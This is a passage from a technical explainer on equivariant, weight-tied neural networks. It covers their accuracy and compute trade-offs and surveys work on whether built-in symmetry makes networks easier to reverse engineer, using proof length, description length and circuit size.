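1. An encoder receives the activations for an image at any of the four rotations and tries to produce the same few active dictionary entries each time.
2. A decoder uses these entries to reproduce the activations for the unrotated image.
3. Multiplying the result by *M* once for each quarter turn gives the activations for the rotated image.

Erdogan and Lucic call the design adaptive because *M* starts as the identity matrix. If the network is already invariant to rotation, *M* can stay that way; otherwise, training adjusts it to whatever symmetry the network has learned.

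To test whether the features were useful, they wrote 180 yes-or-no questions about the images, such as whether a certain shape was present or had a certain orientation. They then trained simple classifiers to answer these questions from a small part of each autoencoder's output. Classifiers that used the reconstructed activations did better with the symmetric autoencoder than with a standard one, even when the standard one had four times as many dictionary entries. Part of the advantage may come from the symmetric autoencoder's more powerful encoder. A standard autoencoder with the same encoder did equally well when 32 entries could be active, but not with 8 or 16. The dictionary entries themselves were best for questions about which shapes were present and worse for questions about orientation, which they are trained to ignore.

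The matrix worked less well on real images. In the later version of the work, it explained 94–95% of the variation in a galaxy classifier, but assuming no change explained 91–92%. For a model trained on blood cells, the figures were 88–89% and 78–81%. The matrix therefore explained between a third and a half of the variation left unexplained by assuming no change. The rest could include regular but nonlinear changes as well as inexact copies, and the matrix can't distinguish them.

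This approach provides much of what weight sharing offers for describing features, and it works on networks that someone else has trained. But weight sharing also guarantees that the circuits behind the four versions are the same, and an autoencoder on a single layer gives no information about the weights. An analyst could learn one matrix, *M*, for the activations entering a layer and another, *N*, for the weighted sums it computes, then check whether the layer's weights *W* approximately satisfy *WM* = *NW*. If they do, she can trace a circuit at one rotation and derive the other three. Erdogan and Lucic leave the connections between layers to future work.

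## What built-in symmetry costs in accuracy and computing power

Ordinary training produces only approximate copies, so an analyst who wants exact ones needs the designer to tie the weights. Olah and colleagues' network with 16 forced rotations classified photographs badly, but nobody had tuned it. More careful comparisons show that built-in symmetry often improves accuracy if the task has the same symmetry. Building in symmetry usually requires extra computation.

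### Why tied weights can improve accuracy

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training examples, including some that treat a picture and its rotated copy differently. If rotation doesn't change the right answer, those settings are wrong, and tying the weights rules them out before training begins.

Earlier theory mostly limited how badly a symmetric network could do in the worst case, so ordinary training might still have found the symmetric answer unaided. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved that the benefit is greater than zero for linear models. They fit a layer of weighted sums to noisy examples of a rule that has the symmetry, then make the fitted layer symmetric by averaging it over the group. If there are *n* examples and *d* inputs, with *n* larger than *d* + 1, the expected test error falls by

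noise variance × (weights without ties − weights with ties) / (*n* − *d* − 1).

The ring layer with four inputs and four outputs has 16 weights, or 4 when they are tied. If the noise variance is 1, tying them reduces the error by 12/20 = 0.6 with 25 examples, but by only 12/995 ≈ 0.012 with 1,000. Every free weight fits some of the noise in the examples, so having fewer helps most when examples are scarce. The formula assumes normally distributed inputs and doesn't cover networks with activation functions.

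Tying weights can help a network generalize even when the ties don't match a symmetry. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* proves that some ties of this kind give nearly the same guarantee as equivariant ties. But the guarantee covers only the gap between the error on training examples and the error on new ones, so badly chosen ties could still make both errors large.

### Rotated digits and upright photographs

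Cohen and Welling's *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) tested group convolutions on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of them. A version with four built-in rotations and about as many weights misclassified 2.28%. Discarding orientation after every layer instead of only at the end raised its error to 3.21%, probably because later layers need the angles of the strokes to detect how the strokes fit together.

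Other designs soon did better. *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* (2016) reported an error of 1.09% with almost 100 times fewer weights than the previous best method. *Fourier Series Expansion Based Filter Parametrization for Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) reported errors of about 0.7% for several equivariant networks.

Built-in rotations also helped on CIFAR10, although its photographs are mostly upright. Cohen and Welling built rotations and mirror images into a 44-layer network, and its error fell from 9.45% to 6.46%. The improvement was smaller, from 5.61% to 4.94%, when both versions trained on shifted and flipped photographs.

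These comparisons keep the number of weights roughly constant, but not the amount of computation. The symmetric networks have fewer filters but apply each one in four or eight versions, so they do about four or eight times as many multiplications. An ordinary network with that much extra computation might have closed part of the gap.

Building in mirror symmetry can have much smaller drawbacks. It hardly changed accuracy in Bökman and Kahl's experiment, and storing sums and differences of mirrored features can even reduce the number of multiplications.

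### When the task has only part of the symmetry

If someone's 6 looks exactly like their 9 upside down, a rotation-invariant network must get one of them wrong. Most people write the two digits slightly differently, such as with a straight tail on the 9, which is presumably how the best networks achieve error rates below 1%.

*General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) measured the effect of building in too much symmetry. Of the 57 networks it tested, some had built-in rotation symmetry and others had both rotation and reflection symmetry. The networks with reflection symmetry did better on digits that were both rotated and mirrored. When the digits were only rotated, the task was easier and the rotation-only networks improved significantly. The networks with reflection symmetry made as many errors as before, because they couldn't use the difference between a digit and its mirror image.

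Even a correct symmetry can hinder a small network. Built-in mirror symmetry would force the arrow-detecting network from the previous section to have a second, unnecessary set of detectors. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) shows that enforcing equivariance can limit what a two-layer ReLU network can compute, and that a larger network can make up for this.

### Colliding objects

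Many researchers expected the benefits of built-in symmetry to disappear with enough data and computing power, because a large network could learn the symmetry on its own. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated collisions between solid objects. Each scene contains 3 to 10 objects whose surfaces consist of triangles. A network receives the triangles' positions at two moments and predicts their positions at the next. Rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct answer in the same way.

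The researchers compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections. The designs are otherwise similar. Both ignore the order of the triangles and move each object as a rigid whole.

The equivariant transformer stores much of its information in groups of 16 numbers, which can represent points, directions and rotations. A linear map from one group to another has 16 × 16 = 256 entries, but because of the symmetry, only nine free weights determine them all. Training therefore took about 61 operations per weight for each token, compared with 6 for the standard transformer.

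To make the comparison fair, Brehmer and colleagues gave both networks the same number of operations, *C*, which they varied from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹. For each budget, they tried several combinations of model size and training length. With practically unlimited data, the lowest losses followed these curves:

- standard transformer: 1.03 / *C*^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 / *C*^0.236

The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every compute budget. The scaling exponents are equal within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that the advantage grows or shrinks with scale. Based on its scaling curve, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss (2^(1/0.268) ≈ 13).

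The 13-fold saving in arithmetic operations overstates the practical advantage. Two models that use the same number of operations could differ by a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently because its code consists of many small operations. Slow code could therefore cancel most of the saving. The largest computing budget was also only about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used.

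In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of different scenes. The equivariant transformer's advantage was much larger when there were few scenes. They also trained the standard transformer with *data augmentation*, which here meant randomly rotating, shifting or reflecting each scene every time it came up. This made it as data-efficient as the equivariant transformer when training repeated the scenes thousands of times. When there was enough data to see each scene only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still did better with the same amount of computation.

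### Forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of symmetry grows with scale. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. They trained four designs on up to 34 million examples and fitted the error to a constant divided by *C*^γ. A larger exponent γ means that extra computation helps more:

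| Network | How it represents directions | γ | Reduction in error from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | more detailed features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

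The gaps also widened when the researchers measured training time instead of operations, so slow code doesn't explain them away.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh use this result to argue against the trend toward dropping equivariance. Supporters of that trend often cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that large models eventually outperform designs with built-in knowledge because they can learn the same structure themselves. Many researchers also believe that a better design changes the error by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent. If the exponents do differ, an unconstrained network falls further behind an equivariant one as computing power grows, so leaving it to learn the symmetry is a mistake at the large scales where people expected this to work.

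The researchers also tried substitutes for built-in symmetry. They penalized the unconstrained network for its errors on five rotated copies of each example, which took six times as much computing power to train and left the exponent unchanged. They then trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Augmentation prevented overfitting, but the gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN kept growing.

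Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, however. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. eSEN's exponent also rose when the researchers gave the network more detailed directional features, which didn't make it more symmetric. Part of the benefit must come from how much geometric detail a network can represent.

The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers, which were unstable on this task, and their unconstrained network got worse as they added layers, while the equivariant networks kept improving up to about 12 to 16 layers. This is evidence against the common worry that symmetric networks are always harder to train, though Brehmer and colleagues suspect that standard transformers benefit from better-tested starting weights. All of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's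 models fit on one graphics processor, so the trend may not continue at larger scales.

### Why AlphaFold 3 dropped equivariance

AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules attached to them (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). Its predecessor used a rotating frame of reference for each amino acid. AlphaFold 3 replaces this part with a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. The module works directly on the coordinates and has no built-in rotational symmetry. Instead, random rotations and shifts expose it to different orientations.

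AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy when the developers removed most of the complexity of the corresponding module. The frames were also awkward to extend from proteins to other kinds of molecules. The developers found that the new system didn't need invariance or equivariance to rotation, so they left both out to make it simpler.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than specialized tools in almost every category. But its developers changed so much at once that this result doesn't show whether dropping the built-in symmetry helped, and the reason they gave for dropping it was simplicity, not accuracy. Dropping it is also less risky in this task, because a predicted shape is equally correct in any orientation.

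### Materials models in 2026

The competition between the two approaches has been closest in models that predict the properties of materials. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, describe a leading model without rotational symmetry, called PET. They also offer a rule of thumb for which symmetries a network can learn. They assume that moving an atom by 0.1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter is one ångström) can noticeably change the prediction, and estimate how many transformed copies of each example would cover all the possibilities:

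| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion (reversing all three coordinates) | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifts within a small repeating cell | about 1 million |
| Reordering 30 neighboring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

The figure for rotation comes from an atom 4 ångströms away, which can lie anywhere on a sphere with a surface area of about 200 square ångströms. Dividing that area into squares 0.1 ångström wide gives 20,000 positions. A large dataset can cover them, partly because it contains similar groups of atoms in different orientations. But no dataset can cover every order of the atoms, so even "unconstrained" models such as PET have built-in symmetry under reordering, as well as under shifts in position.

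PET needed more passes through the data than equivariant models, but each pass took less computation. On SPICE, a collection of small molecules, PET trained for three times as many passes as the published eSEN model and used a similar amount of computation in total, by the researchers' estimate. It predicted energies better than eSEN on all seven subsets and forces better on five.

EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced in February that the largest PET model, with 730 million weights, had reached first place on Matbench Discovery, a public ranking of materials models. In April, *EquiformerV3* (Liao, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reported better results with a strictly equivariant model, whose leaderboard version has only 30 million weights. Mirror Physics, a company that helped develop EquiformerV3, says in its announcement, *A new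 AI architecture advancing the frontier of chemical simulation*, that the model took 3.6 times less computing power to train than PET.

By the end of October, newer models held the top five places. EquiformerV3 was sixth with a combined score of 0.902 and PET eighth with 0.898, while the leader had 0.913. The two approaches are therefore practically tied on this benchmark. The difference in size may matter more to an analyst, because EquiformerV3 has about 24 times fewer weights to explain. But many of PET's extra weights add almost nothing to its running time, so the models differ less in the computing power they need than in their number of weights.

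Better software has also made equivariant models faster to train. Liao and colleagues trained the previous Equiformer 1.75 times as fast, with the same accuracy, by merging redundant steps and compiling the code. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports training two other equivariant designs 5 to 10 times as fast by using compilation and special code for the operation that requires the most computation. Ordinary transformers need less of this work because standard software already suits them.

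### What remains of the asymmetry

A network that learns rotation from examples can match an equivariant one in accuracy and still be slightly asymmetric. Bigi and colleagues tested PET, a network of this kind, on titanium atoms in a symmetric but unstable arrangement. The forces on the atoms should cancel exactly, and an equivariant model leaves them in place. PET's small errors pushed them toward a more stable arrangement. This can be convenient, but it can also cause problems in software that relies on the symmetry staying the same. When PET adjusted about 257,000 crystal structures to lower their energy, 70% kept their original symmetry by a strict test and 88% by a looser one.

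More computing power may not remove the remaining asymmetry. In experiments with small networks, *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) found that augmentation closed the gap in accuracy when it covered every rotation. But the networks' measured asymmetry stayed between about 0.34 and 0.73, even with 313 times the weights and 16 times the data. With built-in symmetry, the asymmetry was less than a millionth, which is rounding error. It's unclear how far this applies to models as large as PET.

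### Approximate ties

A designer who believes a symmetry is only partly correct can encourage it without enforcing it. In a *residual pathway prior*, introduced in 2021, each layer's weights are the sum of two parts, *W* = *S* + *R*. The weights in *S* are tied as the symmetry requires. Those in *R* are free, but training penalizes them more heavily, so the network uses them only where breaking the symmetry improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. In a *relaxed group convolution*, each rotated copy of a neuron uses its own mixture of a few shared filters, and the symmetry is exact if all the copies use the same mixture. More recent work includes *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) and *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026).

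The idea suits tasks such as recognizing photographs, where rotation is sometimes irrelevant and sometimes a useful clue. There is less evidence that it helps when the symmetry is exact. A related method, penalizing asymmetric outputs, lowered accuracy on both the mirrored photographs and the rotated digits in the previous section. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh saw no improvement in the exponent, but they tested only one such penalty and think others might scale differently.

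Approximate ties in the weights are still useful to an analyst. Suppose exact ties would make four weights equal, but training produces 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4. The shared part, *S*, might contain 1.1 for all four, which leaves −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.3 in the remainder, *R*. The analyst can explain *S* once and use *R* as a list of exceptions.

A researcher can't ignore even small exceptions to weight sharing. If the tied weights give a neuron a sum of −0.2 and its exception adds 0.3, the neuron outputs 0.1 after ReLU, while its partners would output 0. Small differences can also build up. If each layer increased the difference between two copies by 10%, it would be almost seven times as large after 20 layers.

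A penalty on the outputs helps an analyst less than built-in symmetry does. Shahverdi and colleagues note that their penalty didn't impose any structure on individual layers, so an analyst would have to work out which neurons match and which don't. Bigi and colleagues make PET's predictions more symmetric by averaging them over many rotations of the input. This doesn't change the weights, so the network is no easier to reverse engineer.

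## Does a simpler structure take less work to explain?

For an analyst, constraints are worth their drawbacks only if the constrained network takes less work to explain. Researchers usually argue that it does by counting things such as free weights, connections in a circuit or active features. These counts are easy to make, but they don't show how long it took to explain the network or whether the explanation was right. Proof length and description length are stricter measures, but neither records how long a person takes to explain the network.

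### Proof length

A good explanation of a network should let researchers guarantee something about it without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a measure of explanation quality. They wrote programs that examine a network's weights and compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A record of the program's run is a proof of that minimum, and the proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

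Tests of this idea used 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.9% of the time on average. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

The longest proof ignores this explanation and runs all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. A shorter one relies on the fact that attention adds up a separate contribution from each number. If the network is right about (10, 50, 10, 30) and (20, 50, 20, 30), then mixing the 10 and the 20 in (10, 50, 20, 30) can't mislead it, apart from small effects of position that the program checks separately. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs use the rest of the explanation as well:

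| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they handle worst cases. Suppose one part of a network contributes 5 points when the largest number is 50 and 1 point when it is 60, while another part contributes 1 and 5 in the same two cases. The total is 6 in both cases. A program that finds the minimum of each part separately can guarantee a total of only 1 + 1 = 2. If the analyst knows that both parts depend mainly on the largest number, the program can add them before taking the minimum, which gives 6. Using this kind of knowledge doubled the guarantee without making the proof noticeably longer.

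Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. But even the best of the short proofs in the table guarantees an accuracy almost 30 percentage points below the true one, although the explanation is mostly right, because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 parts of a network each have an unexplained error of +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1, but a proof has to allow for 1. In one attempt, small errors in several matrices combined into a worst case so large that the guarantee became useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in real networks, which would make the method hard to apply to large networks.

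*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method assesses an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, and that it works regardless of how researchers found the explanation. In principle, researchers could therefore use it to compare networks with and without a constraint.

### Proofs for networks that learned a symmetry

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that had learned a symmetry, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, each network has to identify the one that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Each network has one hidden layer and 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

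The trained networks turned out to be approximately equivariant in each of their two inputs, although nothing in the design required this. For example, if a network adds hours on a clock, *x* and *y*, and its score for each possible answer *z* depends only on *z* − *x* − *y*, then it gives the answer 7 to 3 + 4 the same score as the answer 0 to 0 + 0. A network that gets one sum right must therefore get all of them right. For reorderings, the score depends on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, which undoes *x* on the left of *z* and *y* on the right.

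The weights show where the symmetry comes from. In its most common circuit, the network represents reorderings using five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each reordering rearranges these points. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of points.

Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a proof as follows:

1. Build an idealized copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly.
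2. Run the copy on one input. Because of the symmetry, its right answer leads the best wrong answer by the same margin on every input.
3. For each input, calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the copy's.
4. Count the input as correct if the margin is larger than that difference.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The advantage would grow with the size of the group. Six objects have 720 reorderings, six times as many as five objects, so with the same number of neurons, brute force would take 6³ = 216 times as long and the proof 6² = 36 times as long.

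The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. Many of those networks did not fit the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. In others, neurons in the same circuit measured the points along different directions, which breaks the argument for symmetry. The failed proofs helped the researchers discover that they didn't understand these networks.

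Experiments had been less revealing than proofs. Other researchers had explained the same kind of network differently and supported their explanation with experiments that changed the network's activations and weights. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where that explanation can't be correct, and got results in the same direction. A proof based on the explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have assumed an unnecessarily bad worst case.

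This study doesn't test weight sharing, but it suggests how much work sharing could save. If a designer built in exactly this symmetry, step 3 would be unnecessary, and running the network on one input would prove its accuracy on all 14,400. However, the proof would be just as short if nobody knew what any of the neurons did, so a short proof that relies on built-in symmetry need not show that the analyst understands the computation.

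### Description length

Another approach is to count the bits needed to describe how a network works. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) divide the total into the bits needed to describe each part, to describe the wiring between the parts, and to relate the parts to ideas that people understand. They look for the shortest description that reproduces the network's behavior to within a chosen error.

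Their example is a small classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colors. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each component or wire in the diagram:

| Description | Weights | Components and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and color parts that share a hidden layer | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Animal and color parts kept separate | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

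The separate version is the shortest, and it is also easier to follow, because an analyst can study color without thinking about animals.

However, the ranking depends on how many bits are assigned to each component or wire. With 80 bits instead of 16, the single matrix would need 2,288 bits and the separate version 2,320, so the least informative description would be the shortest. Gauderis and colleagues call their bit values naive and say that the direction of the comparison matters more than the exact values, but changing the values can also reverse the direction.

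Tied weights do very well on this measure. At 8 bits per weight, describing the layer with four quarter-turn copies of each neuron would take 4,608 bits if all 576 weights were listed, but only 1,152 bits plus a short copying rule if the 144 independent weights were listed. But a short description isn't necessarily easy to understand. Gauderis and colleagues say that a shorter description is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the explanation of how the parts relate to human ideas. They don't measure the length of that explanation, which depends on who is reading. They expect compression to help because the patterns a network uses often match concepts people use for the same task, though they acknowledge that this is a conjecture.

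### Few weights that are still hard to explain

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, shows that having few weights can do little to make a network easier to explain. Its best-studied networks read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. They are *recurrent*, meaning they use the same weights at every step, much as a looped transformer reuses its layers.

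The researchers more or less fully understand a network with 32 weights that handles three numbers. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights that handles ten numbers, but failed. The larger network would have 2,624 weights if each step had its own, so sharing had already removed more than four fifths of them.

ARC's strict standard for "full understanding" is also measured in bits. An analyst adds up how surprising each fact in the explanation is, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. The total should be no larger than the number of bits that training used to select the weights. For the smallest network, which has 10 weights and compares two numbers, the researchers checked the signs and sizes of weights (14 bits), made four comparisons between coefficients (4 bits), and confirmed that two pairs of coefficients matched to about 1 part in 2,000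 (22 bits). These add up to 40 bits, which is plausibly what training needed.

That analysis went through every combination of active and inactive neurons. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if all the steps share their weights, so the method is impractical for the 432-weight network. For that network, the researchers looked for features instead. One neuron, for example, tracks the largest number before the most recent one, and several others compute maximums that leave out one number. They used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But most of the trained network's 16 neurons are densely connected and don't correspond to neurons in the handmade version.

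The result shows that a serious attempt to explain a network can fall short even when the network has few weights and shares them all across steps. It doesn't show that sharing is useless, because ARC didn't train a version with separate weights for each step, which might have been even harder to explain.

### Tidier activations and smaller circuits

When a sparse autoencoder can describe a network's activations with few features, researchers often take this as a sign that the network is easier to reverse engineer. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested whether such a network also has smaller circuits. Elimadi used *adversarial training*, in which a program slightly changes each input to cause as much error as possible and the network learns to resist the changes. Earlier work had linked this training to less superposition.

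Two copies of the smallest GPT-2 were trained further on the same billion tokens in the same order, one with these attacks and one without. The task to be explained was how each copy completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". Both copies got more than 99% of these right, so neither was simpler just because it had lost the ability.

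A sparse autoencoder reproduced the attacked copy's activations with 2.65% less error than the ordinary copy's, and fewer of its features were active at the relevant words (1,196 compared with 1,612).

Elimadi then ranked the 32,491 connections in each copy by their estimated importance to the task. The test kept only the top connections and gave the others the values they would have if the names were swapped. A circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference for the right name that it recovers. These are the smallest circuits that reached each level:

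| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Attacked copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

When the required score was 85%, tidier activations made no difference to the size of the circuit, but when it was 95%, the circuit was one-eighth the size. The pattern at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other three attacked models that passed the study's checks, and in a pair of models trained on different text.

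The ratios make the differences between the curves look larger than they are. With 1,000 connections, the two circuits recovered 87% and 91%, which is a modest difference but falls on either side of the 90% threshold. The attacked copy reached 97% with 2,000 connections, fell to 92% with 4,000, and stayed above 95% only from 8,000 onward. If a circuit must stay above 95% rather than just reach it once, the attacked copy's advantage is twofold instead of eightfold. Elimadi also tested only sizes that roughly doubled each time, so circuits that appear tied could differ by almost a factor of two in the number of connections they need.

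This is a reason to be cautious about any comparison that uses a single threshold, including the 16-fold reduction in circuit size that Gao and colleagues reported for weight-sparse models. In Elimadi's study, the two copies were equally good on only one task, and nobody tried to explain the circuits. A person could easily fail to understand a list of 1,000 connections, even though it is shorter than a list of 4,000.

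### Simplified versions that mislead

An analyst can also save work by simplifying a network after training and studying the simpler version. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found that the simpler version can match the original on familiar inputs but differ on new ones.

In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the second layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers simplified this step by keeping only the four strongest of the 32 directions in the vectors that determine attention. The simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version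 often disagreed with it, so an analyst who trusted the simplified version would have underestimated how well the network handles them.

Another simplification was misleading in the opposite direction. The original network spreads its attention slightly, and the researchers made it attend to a single bracket instead. This made little difference on most inputs, but the simplified version did somewhat better than the original on nesting deeper than any seen in training. An analyst relying on it would have overestimated the original network.

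The problem also appeared in a four-layer model trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head left 75% of the model's correct predictions of repeated names unchanged in Java, but only 61% in programming languages it wasn't trained on.

A likely reason is that the strongest signals in a network aren't always the ones that matter in unfamiliar cases. In the bracket network, the simplified vectors still showed whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lost finer distinctions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simpler example, a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest directions in its activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to identify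 the hard feature more accurately.

A built-in constraint avoids part of this problem, because the simple network is the one people run. But analysts simplify constrained networks too, and when Drori pruned weight-sparse models, the results were similarly misleading. An explanation of any network therefore needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to find it.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

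To find out whether a constraint saves work, researchers would need to compare two networks that differ only in that constraint. The networks should be equally capable, because a less capable one may be easier to explain for that reason alone. Analysts should explain the same behavior in both, such as how the network tells which way a dog is facing, and have equally suitable tools for each. A program developed for ordinary networks might miss the structure of a steerable one, while an analyst of the ordinary network should have software that finds rotated copies automatically.

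The explanations have to meet the same standard as well, and Elimadi's results suggest using several levels of faithfulness instead of one. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with unfamiliar inputs, including its mistakes, and how changing particular weights affects its behavior.

Finally, the test has to account for analysts' time. Researchers could give analysts a fixed number of hours and compare their explanations, or set a standard for the explanations and record how long analysts take to meet it. The hours should include finding feature families and learning how the constrained design works. Analysts differ in skill, so the researchers would have to assign them to networks at random and use several networks of each kind.

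Elimadi's study meets many of these conditions. It used the same starting weights, training text, task and circuit-finding tool for both copies of the model, and checked that both could do the task. But it measured the circuits, not how much work people needed to explain them. Elhage and colleagues limited the time people had for their blinded ratings, but the ratings covered the meanings of single neurons, not computations.

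None of the studies cited here has run such a test for weight sharing, either across rotations or across layers. For a fairly small first test, researchers could train several image classifiers with built-in rotations and several ordinary ones to the same accuracy, then ask analysts to explain how each detects curves. They should also include narrower ordinary networks with as few free weights as the symmetric ones, even if these are less accurate. If the narrower networks took just as long to explain as the wider ordinary ones, any time saved on the symmetric networks would probably come from the symmetry rather than from having fewer weights.
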